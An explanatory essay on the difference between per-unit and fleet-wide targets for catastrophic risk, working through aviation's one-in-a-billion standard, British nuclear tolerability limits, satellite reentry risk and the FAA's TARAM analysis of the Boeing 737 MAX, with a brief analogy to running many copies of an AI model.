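# Per-unit and fleet-wide targets for catastrophic risk in aviation, nuclear power and AI

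## Risk per unit and risk across a fleet

Regulators of dangerous machines usually set per-unit targets, which limit how often one machine may fail. The best-known figure in aviation is one in a billion per flight hour, for a failure condition that would destroy an airliner. Nuclear regulators measure how often core damage, meaning severe damage to a reactor's fuel, is expected per year that one reactor runs. A fleet-wide target limits the number of accidents, or the chance of one, across all units over a stated period. Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar choice between per-unit and fleet-wide targets, because they can run many copies of one model at once and every copy adds to total use.

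The distinction matters because the number of accidents can rise while the failure rate falls. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times warned in its editorial *Are We Destined to Die in the Air?* that air traffic was growing much faster than accidents were declining. It estimated that shortly after the turn of the century a major airline accident could happen somewhere in the world every two or three weeks, or roughly 17 to 26 times a year, even with the accident rate still falling. Recent numbers are far lower. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted an average of six fatal accidents a year from 2021 to 2025. "Major" is a loose word, however, and IATA's wider count, which includes tail strikes and landing-gear trouble, came to 51 in 2025. The editorial's arithmetic was sound, but the accident rate fell by enough to outweigh the growth in traffic.

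### From a rate to a number of accidents

Exposure is the total amount of use over which failures can occur. Airlines count it in flights or flight hours and nuclear operators in reactor-years; for AI agents the natural unit would be agent-hours. Multiplying exposure by the per-unit rate gives the expected number of accidents:

expected number = rate × exposure

IATA's figures show the sum at work. It puts the recent rate at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, and average traffic over the same five years at 34.5 million flights a year. That makes about 6.2 fatal accidents a year, in line with the six it counted. (The two have to agree here, since the rate comes from the count. A regulator who sets a target runs the sum forwards, from a rate that nobody has observed yet.)

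An expected number is a long-run average and often a fraction, so people tend to ask for the chance of at least one accident instead. Suppose that each of n units has a small probability p of an accident in a year, and that the units fail independently of one another. One unit gets through the year with probability 1 − p. All of them do with probability (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very nearly e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. Since np is just the expected number:

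chance of at least one accident = 1 − e^(−expected number)

Take 1,000 units, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident per year. The expected number is 0.1 accidents a year, and the chance of at least one is 9.5%. Over ten years the expected number is 1 and the chance of at least one is 63%. With the per-unit rate held at 1 in 10,000, other fleet sizes come out like this:

| Units in the fleet | Expected accidents per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
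| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |

When the expected number of accidents is well below 1, it is almost the same as the chance of at least one accident. The two differ more at higher values. When the expected number is 1, there is still a 37% chance of no accident and a 26% chance of two or more.

The yearly number of accidents is the accident rate multiplied by exposure, so to hold that number constant as a fleet grows, the rate must fall by the same factor by which exposure grows. If exposure grows 7% a year, it doubles in about ten years, so the rate has to halve about every decade. After thirty years, the rate has to be less than a seventh of what it was.

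Oster, Zorn and Strong made the same point about American aviation in *Improving Air Safety* (2001). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) projected that commercial flying would grow 37% between 1999 and 2007, and they observed that an unchanged accident rate would then mean more accidents and deaths than the public might accept. The rate would have had to fall by about 27% to keep the number of accidents constant. They had reason to worry, because the accident rate for jet carriers had hardly changed in two decades.

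Over longer periods, aviation has cut risk per flight by roughly the required amount. Ma (2025), in *Fortune*, cites a 2024 study in which air travel became twice as safe nearly every decade by one metric, which would offset traffic growth of about 7% a year. The improvement is slightly slower in IATA's figures, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. That is a factor of 1.6 in nine years, enough to offset traffic growth of about 5% a year. Flights actually grew by about 2% between 2024 and 2025.

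### One person's risk and a whole society's

Individual risk is the chance that one particular person dies, per year or per hour of exposure. Societal risk is the expected harm, or the chance of a large accident, to a whole population. (Usage varies. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, note that the modern literature keeps "societal risk" for the probability of an event with many deaths.)

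If airlines elsewhere double their flights at the same accident rate, the world will see about twice as many crashes, but a passenger's risk on her own flight stays the same. Similarly, a new reactor at the other end of the country adds almost nothing to the risk for someone who already lives beside one. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took the risk to such neighbours seriously in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). Its assessors calculate the risk to a hypothetical person in the most exposed position, because an average over the whole country can be meaningless. For example, the average Briton's risk of dying while hang-gliding is of no use to people who hang-glide.

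A government is responsible for the safety of its whole population. HSE argued that the relevant risk for a programme of reactors is the risk from the "whole family of plants", since the accident could happen at any one of them. It also noted that people take a single event that kills many people more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, partly because a large accident also causes disruption and raises questions about who is accountable.

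In 1988 HSE judged that one considerable accident per 10,000 years, across all the reactors in a modern British programme, would be just tolerable. Dividing such an allowance among the units is called apportionment. An equal division among 20 reactors would allow each of them one such accident in 200,000 years; among 50 reactors, the figure would be one in 500,000. HSE's 1992 revision kept the reasoning but replaced the programme-wide limit with a limit for each plant, because nobody knew what risks future designs would carry and because governments decide on power stations one at a time, possibly on proposals from competing utilities.

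Satellites show the same difficulty more clearly. Under US government guidelines in place since 2001, each spacecraft that falls back to Earth should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone on the ground. The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023) estimated the total expected casualties on the ground at 0.072 in 2021, or about a 7% chance of at least one, rising to 0.61 a year by 2035 if twelve proposed constellations all went into service. The total could reach 0.61 without any satellite exceeding the limit, because about 6,100 reentries a year, each exactly at the limit, would produce that figure.

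In 2021, the risk to any single person was only about 1 in 13 billion. A plain average over the world's population would be even lower. The FAA thought individual risk was the better measure for such a rare harm, but it acknowledged that the rule for single spacecraft "does not account for cumulative risk".

In the forecast, more than 85% of the 2035 risk comes from launches of SpaceX's Starlink satellites, assuming that pieces of them reach the ground. SpaceX says the satellites burn up completely and called the analysis "deeply flawed", as Frank Landymore reported for *Futurism*. The FAA accepted that the rise in risk would be minimal if SpaceX is right.

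Even with agreed estimates, a yearly limit would be hard to administer. Ailor (2020) noted that test ranges have some guidance on acceptable risk per year, but that nobody had discussed a yearly limit for reentries from large constellations. The FAA later listed the practical problems. A regulator might give the year's allowance to whoever applies first, or split it among the applicants, who would then all have to apply by the start of the year. It would also have to decide whether to count a satellite in the year it launches or the year it falls, and the year it falls may be highly uncertain. When the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the reentry of US commercial satellites, asked for comments, companies that had or planned large constellations preferred to assess each spacecraft separately, while commenters without constellations preferred to assess the total.

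### When units fail together

The formula for the probability of at least one accident assumes that units fail independently, but often they do not. In a common-cause failure, a single cause, such as a flaw in a shared design or a bad software update, makes several units or safeguards fail together.

If the entire risk to the 1,000 units in the earlier example came from one shared flaw, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing accidents in all of them at once, each unit's annual risk would still be 1 in 10,000 and the expected number of accidents would still be 0.1 a year. But the chance of any accident in a given year would fall from 9.5% to 0.01%, and if one unit had an accident, all 1,000 would. Ten years without an accident would also be weak evidence about the fleet's risk, because a fleet with this flaw would have a 99.9% chance of such a record.

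Real fleets lie between these extremes. If a tenth of each unit's risk comes from the shared flaw and the rest is independent, the expected number of accidents is still 0.1 a year, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of losing the whole fleet at once. The expected number is the same for all three fleets, so a limit on it can't distinguish between them. A government that considers a thousand simultaneous accidents worse than a thousand scattered ones therefore needs a separate limit on the chance of a large event.

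A common cause is worse inside a single unit, because it raises the failure rate itself. In HSE's simplified example, a reactor's main feedwater pumps fail about once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails about once in 100,000 demands. Multiplying these gives a rate of 1 in 10 million a year for both failing, which an assessor can accept only if nothing that stops the pumps could also impair the shutdown system. HSE then considers the emergency pumps that remove leftover heat after a shutdown. Two pumps (redundancy) are better than one, unless both depend on the same electricity supply. The assessor may therefore ask for one electric pump and one driven by a steam turbine (diversity).

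Two backups that each fail once in 100 demands will both fail once in 10,000 if they are independent, and once in 100 if whatever disables one always disables the other. Diversity does not always make backups fully independent. HSE cites experiments in which software designers working separately on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes.

### Limits, design targets, goals and triggers

Two targets with the same number can impose quite different obligations. An operator must meet a regulatory limit before going ahead. Under *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* of the US Code of Federal Regulations, a company may start each flight of a launch vehicle only if all risks to the public satisfy the listed criteria, including one for collective risk, measured in expected casualties.

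A design target is a figure that engineers aim for before the unit runs, and they check it by calculation. HSE's assessors wanted a large release of radioactivity to happen no more than once in 10 million reactor-years, but only "so far as reasonably practicable", which allows cost to be considered. HSE also used a benchmark, an intermediate kind of figure. It held that no member of the public should bear a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year from any large industrial plant, and then adopted a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations because designers could now achieve it. Older plants did not necessarily have to meet that benchmark.

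IATA's stated goal for aviation, zero accidents and zero fatalities, is aspirational. Nobody can certify an aircraft against it, because any failure rate above zero means the expected number of accidents is above zero once the aircraft flies. The goal's purpose is to stop people from treating this year's count as good enough.

For units already in operation, an in-service trigger sets the level of observed trouble or estimated risk at which someone must act. British radiation protection had such a trigger for workers, requiring an investigation into the cause once a worker's cumulative radiation dose over five consecutive years reached 75 millisieverts.

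*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes thresholds that determine a decision from thresholds that only inform it. For AI, it recommends using thresholds only to inform decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle a decision alone.

Fleet growth affects design targets and in-service triggers differently. Engineers work to a design target before anyone knows how many units will be sold. A design that meets the target with 100 units in service still meets it with 10,000, although the expected number of accidents is a hundred times higher. Whoever sets an in-service trigger can take the number of units in service into account.

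## The Concorde standard and the one-in-a-billion figure

The one-in-a-billion figure for airliners is a design target that applies to each failure condition separately. A failure condition is a state of the airplane that results from one or more failures or errors, and engineers class it by its worst effect. One example is the loss of every attitude display in cloud, which leaves the pilots unable to tell whether the wings are level. An airliner has many potential failure conditions this severe, so their combined risk can be far higher than one in a billion per hour.

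### How British officials reached the number

An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough, traces the figure to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. It roughly estimated that 10% of those accidents came from hazards in the design of the airplane's systems, as opposed to weather, pilot error and everything else. Concorde's systems, it reasoned, should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). To get from there to a number for one failure condition, the authority assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share:

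10⁻⁶ per hour × 10% ÷ 100 conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

The three inputs vary in quality. The first was a judgement about accident rates at the time, and the second was a rough estimate. The third was an assumption that made the rule workable, because nobody had to count the failure conditions on a particular airplane to use it.

The Concorde standard capped the total probability of all catastrophic failure conditions at 10⁻⁷ but set no number for any single one. It also relied on a separate principle that no single failure, however unlikely, should be able to cause a catastrophe. Checking the total meant calculating the probability of every hazard on the airplane and adding them up, which the British authority found "onerous and somewhat impractical". The equal split solved this problem and went into the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, which applied the Concorde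 approach more generally.

This was a large practical gain because the engineers responsible for the flight controls can show that their own failure conditions are below 10⁻⁹ without waiting for the hydraulics team to finish its analysis. If every condition meets that limit and there are at most 100 of them, the total is below 10⁻⁷, and nobody has to add them up. The method is also strict in that a very safe system can't pass its unused allowance to a worse one. However, the total now depends on the assumption that there are at most 100 conditions, which nobody has to check.

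The number of airplanes does not appear anywhere in the derivation.

### From British requirements to a US rule

American regulators traditionally judged systems by a "single fault" criterion, under which engineers considered what one fault would do to the airplane. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) recounts that systems became more complex and more critical, and that in 1970 the agency revised its rules to cover multiple faults as well. The revised rules used terms such as "improbable" and "extremely improbable", and the 1982 circular attached numbers to them. A catastrophic failure condition had to be extremely improbable, meaning a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. Extremely improbable events were so unlikely that engineers "need not" consider them ever to occur, unless engineering judgement required it. The FAA called the numerical ranges goals and treated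 them as overlapping, because estimates of probability are inexact.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), which replaced the 1982 circular, kept the number at 10⁻⁹ but changed the wording to a fleet-wide test. Extremely improbable conditions were now those that nobody anticipates "during the entire operational life of all airplanes of one type". European authorities harmonized their guidance with the FAA's in the same decade but kept the British requirements' intermediate "hazardous" category, which the FAA had left out.

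For more than twenty years, manufacturers followed a 2002 draft circular, the "Arsenal" draft, which included the hazardous category. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule effective September 2024, brought the regulations into line with that practice and closer to Europe's. It also defined "extremely improbable" for the first time in this part of US law. An extremely improbable failure condition is one "not anticipated" to occur during the combined service lives of all airplanes of the type.

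The legal definition sets a test for a whole fleet and contains no number. The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour appears only in the accompanying circular, which is guidance on how to meet that test. The circular does not have the force of law, and a manufacturer may show compliance in another way.

### What the standard allows

The FAA pairs each class of severity with a maximum probability, so that worse effects must be less likely:

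| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability, in words | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
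| Hazardous | Crew overloaded, or serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

"About" stands for the FAA's phrase "on the order of". For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, a calculated probability can be up to three times the stated value and still pass, so a catastrophic condition at 3 × 10⁻⁹ may comply. For major conditions, the allowance is a factor of two. The FAA may accept a larger factor case by case, because many details of the method affect the result when probabilities are very low. It makes these allowances because data on component failure rates are too imprecise to support exact estimates. It also wants manufacturers to handle that uncertainty conservatively, which is slightly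 at odds with letting them exceed the limit.

A catastrophic failure condition must have a low probability and must also not result from any single failure. The FAA does not accept a probability calculation in place of meeting the second requirement. Engineers have to assume that each component will fail, however reliable it is, and show that the airplane survives each failure. A single failure includes any set of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent, so the requirement also covers common-cause failures.

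The exceptions are narrow. A manufacturer can disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude without doubt that it would not happen, but the manufacturer may not use probabilities to make that case. The FAA may also accept a single failure that is catastrophic only in operating or environmental conditions that are themselves extremely remote. In 1988 the FAA observed that service experience without a particular failure "may be extensive, but it can never be enough" to rule that failure out.

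The 10⁻⁹ calculation is therefore mainly about combinations of failures. The usual method is a fault tree, in which an engineer starts with the catastrophe and works down to the component failures that could jointly produce it. If two failures are independent, she multiplies their probabilities. The FAA reported in 1982 that the most common difficulty with the analyses it received was that they mishandled events that were not independent. Often an analyst had entered one failure at several places in the tree and then combined the entries as if they were separate events.

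If a backup fails and nobody notices for months, the airplane spends that time one failure away from disaster, even though its average risk over its whole life may look acceptable. The 2024 rule therefore has extra requirements for any catastrophe that takes only two failures, where either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding more protection is impractical, that the combined probability of the hidden failures is no more than 1 in 1,000, and that the remaining risk, once one of them has happened, is remote (about 10⁻⁵ per hour).

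Those two caps multiply to 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is ten times too high for a catastrophic condition, so the manufacturer has to get at least one of the probabilities below its cap. In the FAA's examples, if the hidden failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second failure must be held to 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the second failure has a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the hidden failure must be held to 1 in 10,000.

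The standard also does not apply to the strength of the airframe, engine parts that burst through their casing or certain jams of the flight controls, all of which have their own rules. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify pilots' errors, and developers of flight software follow a separate process because nobody can count the remaining bugs. The full 10⁻⁷ was meant to cover only about a tenth of accidents.

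### A fleet-wide test and a per-hour number

The legal definition and the one-in-a-billion figure can conflict for a large fleet. If 5,000 airplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the fleet accumulates 375 million (3.75 × 10⁸) flight hours. A catastrophic failure condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would then produce 0.375 expected events over the life of the fleet, or a 31% chance of at least one. An event that likely is hard to describe as unanticipated, as the legal definition requires.

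If all 100 assumed conditions were at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes over 25 years would be 37.5, or one every eight months, even though each condition would pass the numerical test. With the full factor of three, a single condition would have a 68% chance of occurring at least once, and the expected total would be 112.5.

The same arithmetic can be run for the less severe classes, with one failure condition at the top of each range:

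| Term | Probability per flight hour | Expected events per airplane (75,000 hours) | Expected events in the fleet (375 million hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probable | 10⁻³ | 75 | 375,000 |
| Remote | 10⁻⁵ | 0.75 | 3,750 |
| Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0075 | 37.5 |
| Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ | 0.000075 | 0.375 |

The numbers match the verbal definitions well enough for terms that describe one airplane's life. A probable condition should occur at least once on each airplane, and a remote one need not. The numbers fit less well for terms that describe a whole fleet. An extremely remote condition "may occur a few times" in the life of all airplanes of the type, but the corresponding figure of 37.5 occurrences is more than a few.

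The FAA does not say what probability counts as "not anticipated". If the phrase allows at most a 5% chance, a condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour reaches that limit after about 51 million flight hours, so it fits the phrase only in a fleet of up to roughly 680 of the example's airplanes. For the fleet of 5,000 to stay within 5%, the condition would need a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, seven times stricter than the guidance. To keep the combined chance from all 100 conditions within 5%, each would need a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² per hour.

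Concorde's fleet was too small for the per-hour figure to conflict with the later fleet-life wording. Airlines flew only 14 of the aircraft. Even if each had flown 75,000 hours, far more than any did, the fleet would have accumulated about a million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a single failure condition would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever occurring, and the chance of at least one of the 100 occurring would have been about 10%.

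The FAA defines the per-hour average for an airplane type as the expected number of occurrences over the whole fleet's working life, divided by the fleet's total expected flight hours. The legal test is about the first number, but dividing by total hours removes the effect of fleet size. Engineers usually leave the fleet out of the calculation and divide the probability for one typical flight by its length in hours.

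The fleet-wide test is also limited because it covers only one aircraft type at a time. The FAA says its objective has been to make a catastrophic failure condition so unlikely that it should not occur on any transport airplane to which the standard applies. But it certifies each type separately, and applicants can answer only for their own. If 20 types each had a 5% chance of suffering a catastrophic failure condition, each manufacturer could reasonably say it did not anticipate one, but there would still be a 64% chance that at least one type would suffer one.

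Fleet size can affect how severe a failure is judged to be, although it doesn't change the probability allowed for that severity. The FAA had proposed defining a "small number" of deaths, the phrase that helps separate hazardous from catastrophic conditions, as one death. Boeing, Airbus and others objected that this was too restrictive, and the agency dropped it. The FAA noted that applicants have historically interpreted the phrase differently depending on the size of the airplane, the number of occupants and the size of the fleet, and said it would continue to accept this.

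### Does the FAA's reply hold up?

The FAA cautions against reading the figures as predictions, saying they "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". It says engineers should use them only for hazards that can be controlled statistically, and alongside qualitative judgement. A calculated 10⁻⁹ does not show compliance if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency has left the values unchanged since Concorde because the safety of systems in service "continues to be acceptable".

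The first part of this reply fairly describes current practice, though the number did come from an accident rate. The second part is an empirical claim, and IATA's averages for 2021 to 2025 (34.5 million flights and six fatal accidents a year) allow a rough check. If flights average two hours (an assumed round figure), they total 69 million flight hours a year, and the example fleet of 5,000 airplanes would fly a little over a fifth of them. A fleet of that size is therefore demanding but not absurd.

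If every airplane in the world had systems at the full 10⁻⁷ limit, systems alone would cause about seven catastrophes a year. The actual count from all causes was six, including pilot error, weather and accidents that killed only one person. If systems accounted for a tenth of those accidents, they caused about 0.6 a year, less than a tenth of what the limit would permit. Even if they accounted for half, they caused only three. Assuming a longer average flight would make the actual record compare even better with the limit.

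On this evidence, the FAA is right that the standard has worked. The rate of catastrophic system failures on real airliners must be well below the combined limit. But the evidence does not show that the limit of 10⁻⁹ per condition produced this result. Most conditions may have a calculated probability far below the limit, or the ban on single failures may force manufacturers to add so much redundancy that the limit rarely matters. The FAA can also order changes when a fault appears in service, which removes some conditions before they cause many accidents. Each of these would keep the actual rate below the permitted one, but the limit itself does not guarantee that margin.

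If traffic grew enough, the FAA could decide that service experience was no longer acceptable and tighten the values, but it has not said how many accidents would lead it to do so.

Repeating the British derivation with modern data would give a stricter limit. Six accidents in 69 million hours is about 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, less than a tenth of the British authority's starting rate. With the same 10% share and the same 100 conditions, the limit for each condition would be about 10⁻¹⁰. The FAA might reply that component data can barely support the present limit of 10⁻⁹, so there is little point in demanding a smaller one. That is a serious objection to 10⁻¹⁰, but it applies to the present limit too.

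The assumption of 100 conditions matters more for a modern airplane. According to the FAA, systems such as avionics and fly-by-wire controls are much more integrated than they were in 1970, when the basic safety criteria took effect. The manufacturer itself identifies an airplane's failure conditions by asking what happens if each function is lost or goes wrong. The circular's three objectives for catastrophic conditions are that none results from a single failure, that each is extremely improbable and that the manufacturer deals with hidden failures. These objectives don't limit the number of conditions or the sum of their probabilities.

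If an airplane has 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the total is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is three times the allowance in the original derivation, and the expected number of catastrophes in the example fleet would be 112.5. To keep the total at 10⁻⁷, each condition would have to be at 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the probability of all 300 were instead 10⁻⁹ multiplied by the full factor of three, the total would be 9 × 10⁻⁷, and systems alone would cause nearly as many accidents per hour as the British authority attributed to all causes in the 1960s.

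The count also depends on how engineers describe the airplane. They could list "loss of pitch control" as one condition or list each way of losing it separately, and under a per-condition limit each entry gets its own allowance. The FAA does ask manufacturers to consider conditions in combination, which helps them catch dangerous interactions, but this is not the same as checking the conditions' total probability.

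This is a weakness when judged by the FAA's own aim. The agency now says it introduced the numbers in 1982 mainly to ensure that the growing number of safety-critical systems would not increase the probability of a catastrophic accident. A fixed limit per condition achieves that only while the number of conditions stays within the assumed 100. Returning to the Concorde approach of adding up the probabilities would fix this for a single airplane. Modern software makes the addition much easier than it was in the 1960s, but the sum would still include every error in the individual estimates and would still not account for the number of airplanes.

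### Looser figures for small airplanes

The FAA has accepted much higher probabilities for small airplanes. Its 2011 circular for them, AC 23.1309-1E, limits the probability of a catastrophic failure condition to 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for a typical single-engine piston airplane of up to 6,000 pounds, 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸ for more powerful or heavier types, and 10⁻⁹ for commuter airplanes.

The FAA followed the British derivation with different inputs. Light single-engine airplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility, and system failures caused about 10% of those accidents. The FAA assumed that such a simple airplane had ten catastrophic failure conditions, which gives 10⁻⁴ × 10% ÷ 10, or 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for each condition. This is a thousand times looser than the airliner figure because the accident rate was 100 times higher and the assumed number of conditions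 was ten times smaller.

Small aircraft can also require less analysis. ASTM F3309, an industry standard, provides a simplified safety assessment for them. Lectromec, an engineering company that works on aircraft wiring, says a review of the design and installation is enough under this standard for negligible, minor and major failure conditions, except on Level 2 aircraft (those with two to six passenger seats). Hazardous and catastrophic conditions require more analysis.

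Light airplanes carry fewer people and fly fewer hours, so a looser limit does not have to mean more deaths. But the derivation leaves out fleet size here too. If 5,000 light airplanes each flew 200 hours a year for 25 years, they would fly a total of 25 million hours, and one failure condition at 10⁻⁶ per flight hour would be expected to cause 25 accidents.

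## The Boeing 737 MAX and the FAA's fleet risk calculation

The FAA certifies an airliner type before it enters service, but faults still appear afterwards. For example, a mechanic finds an unexpected crack, a supplier ships a bad batch of parts, or an airplane crashes. The FAA then estimates how much harm the fault will do across all the affected airplanes over the rest of their working lives. Because the estimate covers the whole fleet, the agency may tolerate a fault in 50 airplanes that it would not accept in 5,000.

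The FAA calls this method the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) and issued a handbook for it in 2011. According to its draft policy statement *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, the agency previously had no formal process for such faults except those in engines and auxiliary power units. Its engineers relied on their judgement and, to a lesser extent, on a very loose reading of the certification guidance.

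### From a fault to an expected number of deaths

An engineer starts by working out the chain of events that could lead from the fault to an accident. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review by a US scientific advisory body, gives the general formula:

fleet risk = expected number of occurrences × chance that an occurrence leads to an unsafe outcome × severity

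The expected number of occurrences is the rate at which the fault occurs multiplied by the total remaining flight hours of all affected airplanes. A draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* tells engineers to use the worldwide fleet for American-made airplanes. They must also include airplanes not yet built, unless the manufacturer plans to correct the fault in production. If they lack retirement data, they assume that an airplane flies until it is 35 years old.

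The middle term combines the chances of everything else that has to go wrong before the fault causes an accident, such as a crash or a runway overrun. Severity can be expressed as the average share of the people aboard who die, which the FAA takes from past accidents of the same kind, including those that killed nobody. Fleet risk is then measured in "weighted events", where an accident that kills everyone aboard counts as 1 and one that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1. Multiplying weighted events by the number of people aboard gives expected deaths.

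The formula for individual risk leaves out the fleet:

individual risk = rate of occurrence per flight hour × chance that an occurrence leads to an unsafe outcome × severity

Severity here is always the share of people who die, so the result is one person's chance of dying per flight hour. If an engineer uses average values throughout, fleet risk in weighted events equals individual risk multiplied by the fleet's remaining flight hours.

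### What the guideline values trigger

The 2011 handbook set these values:

| Measure | Guideline | What a higher value means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fleet risk if nobody corrects the fault | 0.02 weighted events for fleets that mainly carry commercial passengers, 0.04 for others | The fault may be an unsafe condition that needs a mandatory correction |
| Individual risk if nobody corrects the fault | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | The same, even if the fleet risk is acceptable |
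| Fleet risk while airlines carry out the correction (the "control program") | 3 deaths | The correction is taking too long |
| Individual risk during the control program | 10⁻⁶ per flight hour | Urgent action may be necessary, and airlines should keep passenger flights to a minimum |
| Individual risk during the control program | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | The airplane is not airworthy and should not carry commercial passengers for any period |

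The FAA also calculates the fleet risk over the next 90 days. That figure has no guideline value, and the agency uses it to decide which faults to deal with first.

According to the National Academies, the FAA started from the average risk to passengers on U.S. airliners, about 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. The first individual guideline is therefore ten times the normal risk of flying, and the "not airworthy" level is a thousand times the normal risk. The values of 0.02 and 3 agree for an airplane with 150 people aboard, since 0.02 × 150 = 3. For an airplane of that size, airlines have until the expected deaths reach the number that made the fault unacceptable to fix the fault.

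The Corrective Action Review Board reviews the results and decides whether to require a correction through an airworthiness directive, a binding order to the airplane's operators. In the most urgent cases the FAA issues an emergency directive. It can also adopt a rule immediately and take public comments afterwards, or propose a rule and wait for comments if there is time. If a fault is clearly urgent from the start, the FAA can act before doing the TARAM calculation.

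The guideline values don't require the board to act, and the board can consider other factors. Only the FAA Administrator can ground an airplane type. The agency has no numerical threshold for doing so, and the National Academies thought it shouldn't have one.

### One fault in a small fleet and a large one

Suppose that a valve sticks once in a million flight hours, that one stuck valve in 1,000 causes a crash, and that nobody survives. The individual risk is 10⁻⁶ × 1/1,000 × 1, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is also the most that the certification guidance normally allows for a catastrophic failure condition. As before, each airplane will fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years:

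| | 50 airplanes | 5,000 airplanes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remaining flight hours | 3.75 million | 375 million |
| Expected stuck valves | 3.75 | 375 |
| Individual risk per flight hour | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Fleet risk (weighted events) | 0.00375 | 0.375 |
| Compared with the guideline of 0.02 | Less than a fifth of it | Almost 19 times higher |

Passengers in both fleets face the same risk, one hundredth of the individual guideline. Yet the FAA would have a strong case for ordering a correction in the large fleet and little case in the small one. With 150 people aboard each airplane, the large fleet would have 2.25 expected deaths a year, so the airlines would have about 16 months to replace the valve before the expected total reached 3.

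The individual guideline covers the opposite problem, a severe fault in a fleet with few flight hours left. For example, 50 old airplanes might each have only 2,000 flight hours left and a much worse fault that gives every passenger a risk of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The fleet has 100,000 hours left, so the fleet risk is 0.015, which meets the fleet guideline. But the fault fails the individual guideline because it exposes the people on board to an extra risk 15 times the normal risk of flying.

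The two guidelines are equally strict when a fleet has 200,000 flight hours left (0.02 ÷ 10⁻⁷), which is less than three airplanes would fly in 25 years of service. The individual guideline matters mostly for tiny fleets, fleets close to retirement, and flights that are much more dangerous than average. The fleet guideline is stricter for nearly every other airliner fleet.

### The Lion Air crash and the FAA's projection

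On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The airplane had flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. The sensor was wrong by 21 degrees. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise the nose.

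Boeing sent operators a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the next day. The directive told crews to use an existing checklist for a "runaway stabilizer", in which the horizontal part of the tail moves without a command from the pilots. Neither document mentioned MCAS. The FAA regarded the directive as an interim measure and had already decided that Boeing would have to change the design.

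In their TARAM analysis of 3 December, FAA engineers estimated that without a change to MCAS, a future fleet of 4,800 MAX airplanes would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over 30 years, even with the directive in force. That is about one crash every two years, with over 2,900 deaths in total. (Good Morning America gave the life of the fleet as about 45 years.) The engineers assumed that each crash would kill everyone aboard, plus five people on the ground for every 100 occupants.

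Fifteen such crashes count as nearly 16 weighted events, almost 800 times the guideline of 0.02. If each of the 4,800 airplanes flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet would fly 432 million hours, and the individual risk would be about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. That is several times the normal risk of flying but only about a third of the individual guideline. On these assumptions, a regulator who considered only the average risk to each passenger would not have classed the fault as unsafe.

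### Why the MAX kept flying

The FAA let the MAX carry passengers while Boeing worked on the software, which the agency expected to be ready by July 2019. Most of the 15 projected crashes would have involved airplanes that Boeing had not yet built, so the projection conflicts less with that decision than it seems to.

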